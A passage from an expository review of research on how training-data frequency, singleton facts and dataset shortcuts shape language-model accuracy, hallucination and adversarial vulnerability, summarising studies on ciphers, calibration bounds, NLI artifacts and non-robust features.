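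The evidence on input probability is much weaker. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of natural sentences into rot-13 and 11% of shuffled ones. But in two of the preprint's four comparisons of common and rare items in a counting task, accuracy was higher on the rare items, although the differences were small. Since McCoy and colleagues predicted only that input probability would sometimes matter, few results could contradict their prediction.

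### A model trained to reason

GPT-4 became more accurate on ciphers when the researchers prompted it to work step by step, but both effects remained. OpenAI then released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of their tests on a preview version of o1.

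On rot-13, o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. The gap was 45 percentage points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4. The odds calculation can account for o1's wider gap, although it seems to conflict with the idea that stronger models show a smaller effect. A very weak model gets even probable sentences wrong and a very strong one gets even improbable sentences right, so the gap should be widest somewhere in between.

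The improvement was larger for rare tasks. Earlier models were poor at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word. GPT-4 got only 3% right, but o1 got 99.9%, compared with 100% for first letters. o1 also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the other tasks. Because near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With ciphers, it did equally well on shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was a probable sentence, but better on 13 when the answer was less probable.

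OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it contained, giving the researchers a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks where they varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens for improbable answers. It also used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, and for shifts of 12 than for shifts of 13, although accuracy was almost identical within each pair. For the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts were nearly the same. Token counts can therefore sometimes reveal a difference in difficulty when error rates do not.

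McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects might survive. A reasoning model still writes its reasoning one token at a time, so it may drift toward probable text. It may also favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible-looking answer. They could not tell these explanations apart because they could not see the reasoning. Either way, a model that can write and run a short program should avoid the problem, because a program that shifts letters works equally well on any sentence.

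The o1 results are two years old, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do on these ciphers. Using altered riddles, Fascendini and colleagues found a similar bias toward familiar text in much newer models. But their experiment varied how closely a question resembled a famous riddle, not how probable the correct answer was as text.

### Measuring frequency when the training text is secret

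OpenAI does not publish the training text of its GPT models, so outsiders can't count how often it mentions rot-13. McCoy and colleagues used C4 as a stand-in and searched it for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13". They checked the results by hand because some were about unrelated things, such as a gene called ROT2. Searching for encoded text worked badly because an encoded word can also have an unrelated meaning. For example, a shift of 25 turns "stop" into "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

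According to the preprint, this method rests on several assumptions. The secret training text must contain the different shifts in roughly the same proportions as C4. The search phrases must find a representative sample of documents. The shifts that people mention most must be the ones they give the most examples of, because a model can learn little about a cipher from its name.

The first assumption has some support. Pig Latin has several variants, which differ in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel, and McCoy and colleagues found these variants in similar proportions in C4 and in the Pile, another public collection. The cipher results fit less well. A shift of 13 (rot-13) is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents, since rot-13 appears mostly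 on forums and the other two shifts appear mostly in explanations of ciphers. This is possible, but if an unknown mix of documents can account for any mismatch, the frequency explanation becomes hard to refute.

Most sentences never appear in any corpus, so estimating their probabilities by counting would give zero. The researchers instead used estimates from GPT-2, an older language model, which assumes that a language model's probabilities reflect how common a piece of text really is.

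### When researchers choose the frequencies themselves

Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (2026), tested this assumption with a language of their own. It consists of the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English words. The researchers decided how probable each number should be, drew samples from that distribution and trained small networks similar to GPT-2 on them, starting from random weights. They could then compare the network's probabilities with the true ones. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

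D(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)],

where q(x) is the true probability of the number x and p(x) is the network's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

When every number was equally probable, training reduced the divergence from 0.228 to 0.004. The network also did well when the probabilities rose and fell in a wave that repeated every ten numbers, where training reduced the divergence from 0.427 to 0.007. The last word of a number is enough to show where it falls in this wave, since numbers that end in "two" or "twelve", such as "one hundred and thirty two" and "one hundred and twelve", all fall at the same point.

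But when the wave repeated every three numbers, the divergence rose slightly, from 0.688 to 0.732. To learn this pattern, a network has to work out the remainder when a number is divided by three, which can't be read from any single word. The network gave neighbouring numbers nearly equal probabilities. So a model can reproduce a difference in frequency from its training data only if it can tell the common items from the rare ones.

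All numbers were equally common in training, so each should have had a probability of about 1 in 2 million. The study's other main finding is that the network gave noticeably higher probabilities to the numbers from one to ten and to multiples of ten, with "one" the highest. These probabilities rose and fell with how often the words appeared as parts of longer numbers. Shortness alone does not explain this, because "eleven" to "nineteen" are also single words and did not stand out in the same way.

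Of the 1,101,101 numbers in this language that begin with the word "one", only the number 1 ends there. After an opening "one", the network should therefore end the number about once in 1.1 million times. But its training text also contains many longer numbers that end in "one", such as "forty one". Ranga and colleagues conclude that the network partly fails to distinguish these contexts and gives "one" too much probability as a complete number.

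This matters for any explanation that cites frequency, because frequency can be counted in more than one way. "One" is no more common than 1,304,562 when we count complete numbers, but it is among the most common strings of words in the language, and here counting strings of words was the better guide to the network's mistakes. A similar bias might distort GPT-2's estimates of how probable a sentence is. It is unlikely to matter when comparing a news sentence with a shuffled one, but it could in finer comparisons.

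Ranga and colleagues argue that their findings apply to natural language too. They may be right, but their network had only 6.3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 37 words and symbols. The link between the bias and the longer numbers is also only a correlation. Researchers could test it directly by removing most of the longer numbers that end in "one" from the training data and checking whether the bias shrinks.

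### Are rare tasks simply harder?

In some of the comparisons, the rare task may be harder for reasons unrelated to the training text. Rot-13, for example, has an advantage over other shifts because the alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or backward gives the same result. A model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets rot-13 right but gets rot-12 wrong. The contrast between a shift of 2 and shifts of 1 and 3 is more convincing evidence that the training text matters, because none of these has that advantage and a shift of 2 lies between the other two in size. GPT-4 got only 2% right on a shift of 2.

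The evidence from second-letter acronyms is also open to doubt, because models receive text as tokens, not letters, and the first letter of a word may be easier to recover than the second. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a spelling test of 1,000 words, and both got over 99% right, so the information about letters was available. But spelling out a word is a different task from picking out its second letter without spelling it first.

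The sorting experiment has a better control because it tests numbers as well as words. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in C4. With numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which are mentioned about equally often in C4. The similar scores for numbers suggest that reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

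Pig Latin allows an even closer comparison, because four of its variants differ only in how they treat words that begin with a vowel. "And" becomes "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay", and no ending seems much harder than another. Yet GPT-4's accuracy in translating from English rose with how common the variant was, from 23% for the rarest to 42% for the most common.

For the probability of the answer, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The effect generally remained after they allowed for the length of the text and the probability of the input. In the task of swapping articles, the probabilities of input and output were too closely related to separate this way. The researchers therefore ran four versions, varying the direction of the swap and whether the input or the output was grammatical. GPT-4 scored 62%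 and 83% when the output was grammatical, and 57% and 5% when it was not. Counting gave a similar result: GPT-4's accuracy followed how common the correct number is in web text more closely than how large it is. (Number frequency also affects arithmetic.)

Rot-13 provides the cleanest control because encoding and decoding are the same operation, so any difference in accuracy between them has to come from the text or from the model's experience with it. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the natural sentences correctly but encoded only 21% of them. This is what we would expect if probable outputs are easier to produce, since decoding ends in English and encoding ends in gibberish.

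Web text might show people decoding rot-13 more often than encoding it, so the gap between the two could come from how common the task is rather than how probable the answer is. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train a model on equal numbers of examples in each direction and see whether it still decoded better than it encoded.

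## Invented facts and the share of facts seen only once

Unlike rot-13 decoding, birthdays follow no rule that a model can learn. If the training text leaves out a person's birthday, the model can only guess or decline to answer. Models often guess, which usually produces a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season.

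Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training text, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that others would occur even if the text had no errors. Under certain conditions, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to calculate a lower limit on how often a model invents facts.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

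Suppose a training set contains ten statements, each giving someone's birthday. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other three are about a plumber, a teacher and a student, who appear once each. The missing mass is the share of future statements from the same source whose facts do not occur in the training data. Here, it is the probability that the next statement is about someone new.

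It may seem impossible to estimate this from data that, by definition, lacks those facts. But suppose we set aside one of the ten statements at random and check whether its subject appears in the other nine. Einstein and Curie always will, while the plumber, the teacher and the student never will. The statement we set aside therefore has a 3 in 10 chance of being new to the rest, which is a reasonable estimate for the eleventh statement too. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's:

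missing mass ≈ (number of facts that occur exactly once) / (number of training items)

The right-hand side is the singleton rate, which some researchers call the monofact rate. It is a share of statements, not of people, so in the example, where three of the five people appear once, it is 3/10 (30%) rather than 3/5 (60%). An estimate from ten statements is very rough, but the error shrinks approximately in proportion to 1/√n as the number of statements n grows.

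A sample with many singletons has probably missed many other facts of the same kind, although the model has seen each singleton once. More data may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, the share of items that occur once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which can turn repeated facts into singletons.

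### Why a calibrated model invents facts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to the facts that a language model generates. If a model is calibrated, all the statements to which it gives roughly the same probability together make up the same share of real text as of the model's output.

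In the birthday example, about 30% of new statements in real text concern people who are absent from the training data. A calibrated model therefore has to produce unseen statements about 30% of the time. It has no information about these people's birthdays, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements are false. The model could avoid errors by repeating only the ten training statements, but it would then be badly calibrated, because it would assign no probability to 30% of real text.

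The formal version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With a million training documents, the last term is only 0.7 percentage points. The third term is negligible when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as they do in sentences about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why, because a writer can vary every detail. But for bare birthdays, which have only 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term would be 300/364, or about 0.82, so the bound would be almost useless.

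The proof assumes that the training documents are true and independently sampled, that each contains at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule.

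If half of all lunch reports occur once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The titles of books and articles usually appear in many catalogues, CVs and reference lists, so the bound gives no reason for a model to invent references. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, and one legal filing with invented cases led to a $5,000 fine. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may invent titles because it lacks the capacity to store them all. The bound also doesn't cover a summary that contradicts its source, or a web agent that names a button missing from the page it is reading, because in both cases what is true depends on the text in the model's input.

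### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound by comparing generating statements with judging whether a statement is valid. The judging task is a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors.

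A model can fail an item in two ways. It can accept a false statement, but only by giving that statement a relatively high probability, which means that it would also generate it relatively often. Or it can reject a true statement by giving it a low probability. If the model is calibrated, the statements below the threshold have the same total probability in its output as in real text. There are few valid statements among which to divide that probability, so most of it must go to errors. Both kinds of misjudgement therefore imply errors in what the model writes:

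error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test. δ measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between how often real text lies above the threshold and how often the model's output does.

Ordinary next-word training should keep δ small. If the model's output lay above the threshold more often than real text did, scaling down the probabilities above it would improve the model's predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

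Nobody can judge a birthday claim about a person who is absent from the training data, so the misclassification rate for such claims is high. Kalai and colleagues use this to recover the singleton bound, now for models that answer prompts and whose training text includes some answers of "I don't know". For birthdays, with s as the singleton rate and N as the number of training items, it becomes

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

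If 20% of birthday items concern people mentioned once, a base model is predicted to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, before correction terms are subtracted. With perfect calibration, these terms lower the guaranteed minimum to 7.7% for a million birthday items and to 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate or below it, so no proof could raise the minimum much above 20%.

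Kalai and colleagues also explain errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The word contains one D, and the training text surely contains enough information about spelling. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counts letters reliably by spelling the word first. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the error to a poor model, meaning one that does not represent the task well. They assume that the two models had similar training data, but training a model to reason changes the training signal, so the comparison doesn't isolate a fault in the architecture.

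The trigram model, a much older design, provides a cleaner example. It predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should be followed by "his mind". The model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give the same probabilities for the next word and will be wrong at least half the time on average, however much training data it has.

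### Counting facts in real training text

Before this theory appeared, researchers had found that models do poorly on rarely mentioned facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied models whose training text was public. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

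The counts were approximate. In a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mentioned both names still mattered, because when two names, such as Dante and Florence, appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

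Questions about rare facts may simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This shows that those questions were not hard to understand, but their answers may still have been hard to remember.

Retraining gave stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a selection of questions, which removed about 30% of C4. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but changed little on those that had few, because the first model already did badly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. A comparison with questions whose documents remained would have shown how much of the drop came from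 the shorter training.

The counts were also similar across five collections of text, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. This supports McCoy and colleagues' use of C4 as a stand-in for secret training data, at least for facts.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts through size alone, and they thought having the model look up documents was more promising. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) later reported the same decline in accuracy from popular to obscure subjects for GPT-4 and Llama 2. Developers have since replaced all these models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Low accuracy also doesn't always mean hallucination, because a model that declines to answer lowers its accuracy without inventing anything.

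### Varying the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound by creating training sets with different singleton rates. They drew facts from Pareto distributions, in which a few items are very common and many are rare. By changing the shape of the distribution, they produced samples ranging from those full of repeated facts to those in which nearly every fact appeared once.

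They began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each training fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. Such a model might hallucinate by attaching one film's director to another film's cast. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. But the singleton rate alone would have overestimated hallucination by a factor of two. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they use the bound to predict the direction of the effect, not exact rates.

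They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on synthetic biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less at lower rates. However, in a sample of fixed size, a lower singleton rate usually means fewer different biographies, so the models may have hallucinated less partly because they had fewer facts to learn.

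Since the bound subtracts miscalibration, it allows a less calibrated model to hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns made models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. In one experiment with the smaller T5 model, the singleton rate was 27.65%, and they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the final third of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. When they prompted the model for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same as before the change, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

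Miao and Kearns explain that repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it generates those more often and statements it is less sure of less often. This lowers the share of false statements in free writing without giving the model new knowledge. Repetition would do little to help someone asking about a particular obscure person. They acknowledge that it could also make the model bring up the repeated facts too often.

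The benefit also depended on the architecture. Repetition late in training helped both T5 models but increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of modern chatbots. Repetition early in training reduced GPT-2's hallucination by 8–10%. The 40% reduction is therefore poor evidence of what developers could expect from a current commercial model.

### New statements, false and true

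Miscalibration can reduce hallucination, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, even a badly calibrated model can reliably avoid hallucination altogether only by never generating anything new. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside the training data. Since all the training statements are true by assumption, every hallucination is an innovation. Almost every innovation is also a hallucination, because the model cannot distinguish unseen facts from unseen falsehoods.

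Let K be the largest possible number of true facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. For any δ between K/|U| and 1, Das and Srivastava prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × [1 − K/(δ|U|)]

This δ is a tolerated risk of error, not the measure of miscalibration above. If K/|U| is 1/365, then with 95% probability, at least 94.5% of the model's new output is false.

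Under Kalai and Vempala's weaker assumptions, one correction term in the original lower bound on the hallucination rate grew with the amount of training data. With enough data the bound would fall to zero, so the theory did not rule out eliminating hallucination by adding data. Das and Srivastava's bound has no such term. However large the training set, a model that still generates new statements will usually hallucinate at a comparable rate.

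Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided whether a sentence could be a review, not whether it was true, so this is weak evidence about invented facts. (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study error rates in a more abstract theory that does not use singleton counts.)

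Assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where known compounds provide clues about unknown ones. It would also leave a model almost no chance of discovering anything. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a frontier, which is a set of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling whether they are true. If each statement has a 20% chance of being true, a model that generates them should make one discovery for every four hallucinations. At 50%, it should make one discovery for every hallucination.

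Their theory bounds the expected rate of discovery from above and below, and both bounds rise with the singleton rate. To test it, they fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose materials with requested properties. The training formulas came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a copy from September 2025. In this experiment, a singleton was a set of chemical elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred in only one training example.

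As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b found within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. The models also did better at proposing changes to DNA sequences when there were more singletons. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, discoveries and hallucinations both increased with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts. On the newer materials, between 98% and 99% of the model's proposals were new at every singleton rate, and a higher rate made more of them correct.

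Training sets with more singletons usually have more variety, which could by itself explain the improvement. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore built training sets of 10,000 examples that each covered 5,000 sets of elements, and varied only how many of those 5,000 appeared once. Discovery still increased with the singleton rate. When they trained for three or five passes through the data instead of one, calibration worsened most at high singleton rates and the trend disappeared. The theory also predicts that the trend weakens in this case.

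These experiments are good evidence that examples seen once can help a model propose correct new materials. They test the theorem less directly. In the theorem, the singleton rate indicates how much a random sample has missed, but here the researchers set the rate by choosing the examples, and that choice doesn't change what materials exist. Their measure of discovery is also narrow, because a proposal counts only if it matches the formula in the database, and the prompt lists the material's elements and describes its structure.

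### Why a chatbot answers instead of declining

The singleton bound applies to well-calibrated base models, so it doesn't show that every AI system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of text.

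Kalai and colleagues argue that chat models still invent answers, despite being trained to decline some questions, because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for errors. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would gain one point and a wrong answer would lose nine, so guessing would raise the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

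This is another explanation based on the training signal, and it is plausible because developers want high scores. It shows which behaviour the benchmarks reward, but not how much those rewards shaped any particular model.

A mechanistic explanation has to identify what inside the network makes it answer or decline. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few active at a time. They found features that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

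Ferrando and colleagues found these features in a base model, but changing them in the chat version altered whether it refused to answer. They suggest that chat training used a mechanism the base model already had. Their initial experiments also indicated that the features disrupt later attention components that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

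This suggests one possible account of hallucination. If a chat model declines to answer by default, but recognising a name suppresses the refusal, it may invent an answer when it recognises a name but has not learned the fact the user wants. Kandpal and colleagues' counts show that a name can be common in the training text even when it rarely appears with the right answer.

The statistical and mechanistic accounts make different predictions. Researchers can use the singleton rate to estimate a minimum error rate for a whole class of facts before training a model, whatever its architecture, but not to predict which questions a chat model will decline. They may be able to predict whether the model will answer a particular question from its recognition features, which they can also use to change its behaviour without changing the training data. These features don't show how many facts the training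 text left out.

An experiment could take people whose birthdays each appear once in the training text and compare those whose names appear often elsewhere in the text with those whose names rarely do. The singleton account alone gives no reason to expect a difference between the groups. If recognising a name makes a chat model less likely to refuse, the model should invent more birthdays for people with common names and decline more often for people with rare ones.

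## Misleading patterns in the training data

Models get rare facts wrong because the training data contains too little about them. They can also make errors when examples are plentiful if the data contains a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

Suppose engineers train a network to tell cows from camels, using equal numbers of photographs of each. In these photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels do not. A network that labels every photograph with grass "cow" and every other photograph "camel" will be right 95% of the time. It will mislabel every cow on a beach, but its overall accuracy won't reveal the problem, because it will also score about 95% on test photographs from the same collection.

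Further training may do little to correct this, because a network that detects grass already gives the correct label a high probability for 95% of the photographs. Only the other 5% train it to recognise a cow. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions a real case in which a network labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human. In its training photographs, guitars tended to appear with people, not monkeys. X-ray models also relied on a shortcut when they used chest drains to detect collapsed lungs.

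### Clues in language datasets

Some of the best-known shortcuts come from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise, such as a photo caption, and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

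In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

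The workers had left clues, which researchers call annotation artifacts. To write a contradiction quickly, they often used "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a neutral sentence, they often added a purpose or a cause. Some of the workers' habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence entailed by "Two dogs are running through a field". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

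To find out whether full models depended on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the clues inflated the models' scores, although the hard questions may also be harder in other ways. A score of 72.7% is still far above chance, so the models had probably learned more than these clues.

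Deleting the easy questions might not solve the problem. If developers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would appear only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which would create a new clue.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen predicted specific errors from a different pattern. When every word of a MultiNLI hypothesis also appears in its premise, the answer is usually "entailment". They counted 2,158 training examples that fit this pattern and 261 that contradict it. For hypotheses that copy an unbroken run of words from the premise, the counts were 1,274 and 72, so a model that always answered "entailment" would be right on about 95% of these examples. It would be wrong, however, about "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".

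Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Such rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. To make the test fair, the researchers used only verbs that occurred in each relevant construction at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data. They also chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination.

Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, an early transformer, were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment. When it was not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". These low scores suggest that the models followed the shortcut, since a model that did so would score close to zero. Scores near 50% would have been less informative because they could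 simply mean that the models were confused.

Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the errors, which is good evidence that the shortage of counterexamples contributed to them. These results date from 2019, so they are weak evidence about current models. *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (Bhullar, 2023) reported a bias from annotation artifacts in ELECTRA Small, a somewhat later model, and also tried to correct it with additional training data.

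### Adversarial examples

People can see grass and read the word "nobody", so they can check a dataset for these shortcuts. Adversarial examples are a harder case. These are inputs that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier get them wrong.

An attacker keeps the weights fixed, unlike in training, and computes how to change each pixel to make the correct label less probable. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeats this in small steps and scales the total change back whenever it exceeds a limit, ε.

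In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.25% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but none when the attack changed each photograph by up to ε = 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers that make up a photograph, a change of that size would alter each number by less than 1% of its full range.

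Ilyas and colleagues argued that these errors arise because the network has learned a real pattern in the data. Earlier explanations had attributed them to the large number of pixels or to the network fitting accidents of its training sample. Suppose photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture that people cannot see, and photographs of dogs do not. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using this texture. Because the texture is faint, an attacker could add it to a photograph of a dog with a tiny change and cause the network to label the dog a cat.

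They define this idea mathematically for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Let f(x) be a number that measures some pattern in image x, scaled so that its average is zero. The pattern is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is fragile if an attacker, by choosing the worst permitted change δ for each image, can reverse that agreement:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] < 0

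Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns "non-robust features". They are patterns in the input, however, not directions in a network's internal activity.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

If fragile patterns help identify cats and dogs, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in five steps.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
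2. For each training photograph, they chose a new class. In one version of the experiment, they chose it at random. In another, they always took the next class in the list, so that cats became deer and deer became dogs.
3. They changed the photograph slightly, with ε = 0.5, until the network assigned it to the new class.
4. They gave the changed photograph the new class as its label. To a person, the result looked like an ordinary photograph with the wrong label.
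5. They trained a second network on these images only, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine broad groups of animals. These are the accuracies on unaltered test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine animal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
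| Changed photographs, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second network does much better than the 10% accuracy that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. The training images with the random label "cat" show ships, frogs and trucks, so their visible content is almost useless for predicting the label. But they share the change that made the first network classify them as cats. If that change consists of patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats, the second network learns those patterns and uses them to recognise real cats. If the change only exploited an accidental flaw in the first network, the second network would have learned nothing useful about cats.

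One objection is that the small changes may have added a little visible evidence for the new class. Gabriel Goh measured this leak and found it could account for a small amount of accuracy in the version with random labels. The version with shifted labels largely overcomes the objection, because learning from the visible content there leads the network to call a cat a deer, which lowers its score on real photographs.

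In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. They started with a robust network, one trained on attacked images with their correct labels (adversarial training). For each original photograph, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activity in the network's second-to-last layer as the photograph did. The new images should therefore contain the patterns that the robust network used, and any other patterns in them should be unrelated to the label.

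A network trained in the ordinary way on these images classified 85.4% of normal test photographs correctly. Under attack with ε = 0.25, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original photographs. When the researchers built the images from an ordinary network instead of a robust one, accuracy under attack was 0.8%. They used the same training method in all three cases, and the results held when they trained other architectures on the images.

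This is strong evidence that vulnerability depends partly on the training data. But the researchers used a network to decide which patterns to keep, and nobody has a list of the fragile patterns in CIFAR-10 or a way to count them directly. Their explanation is based on data, but it does not yet rest on an observable quantity like word overlap in MultiNLI.

Fragile patterns could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks trained on similar data may learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that separately trained networks share fragile patterns less than they share robust ones, which complicates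 this account. They may still share enough fragile patterns for attacks to transfer.

Some adversarial examples do not fit this explanation. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer between networks, and a classifier trained on them did not learn to recognise ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

### More features than dimensions

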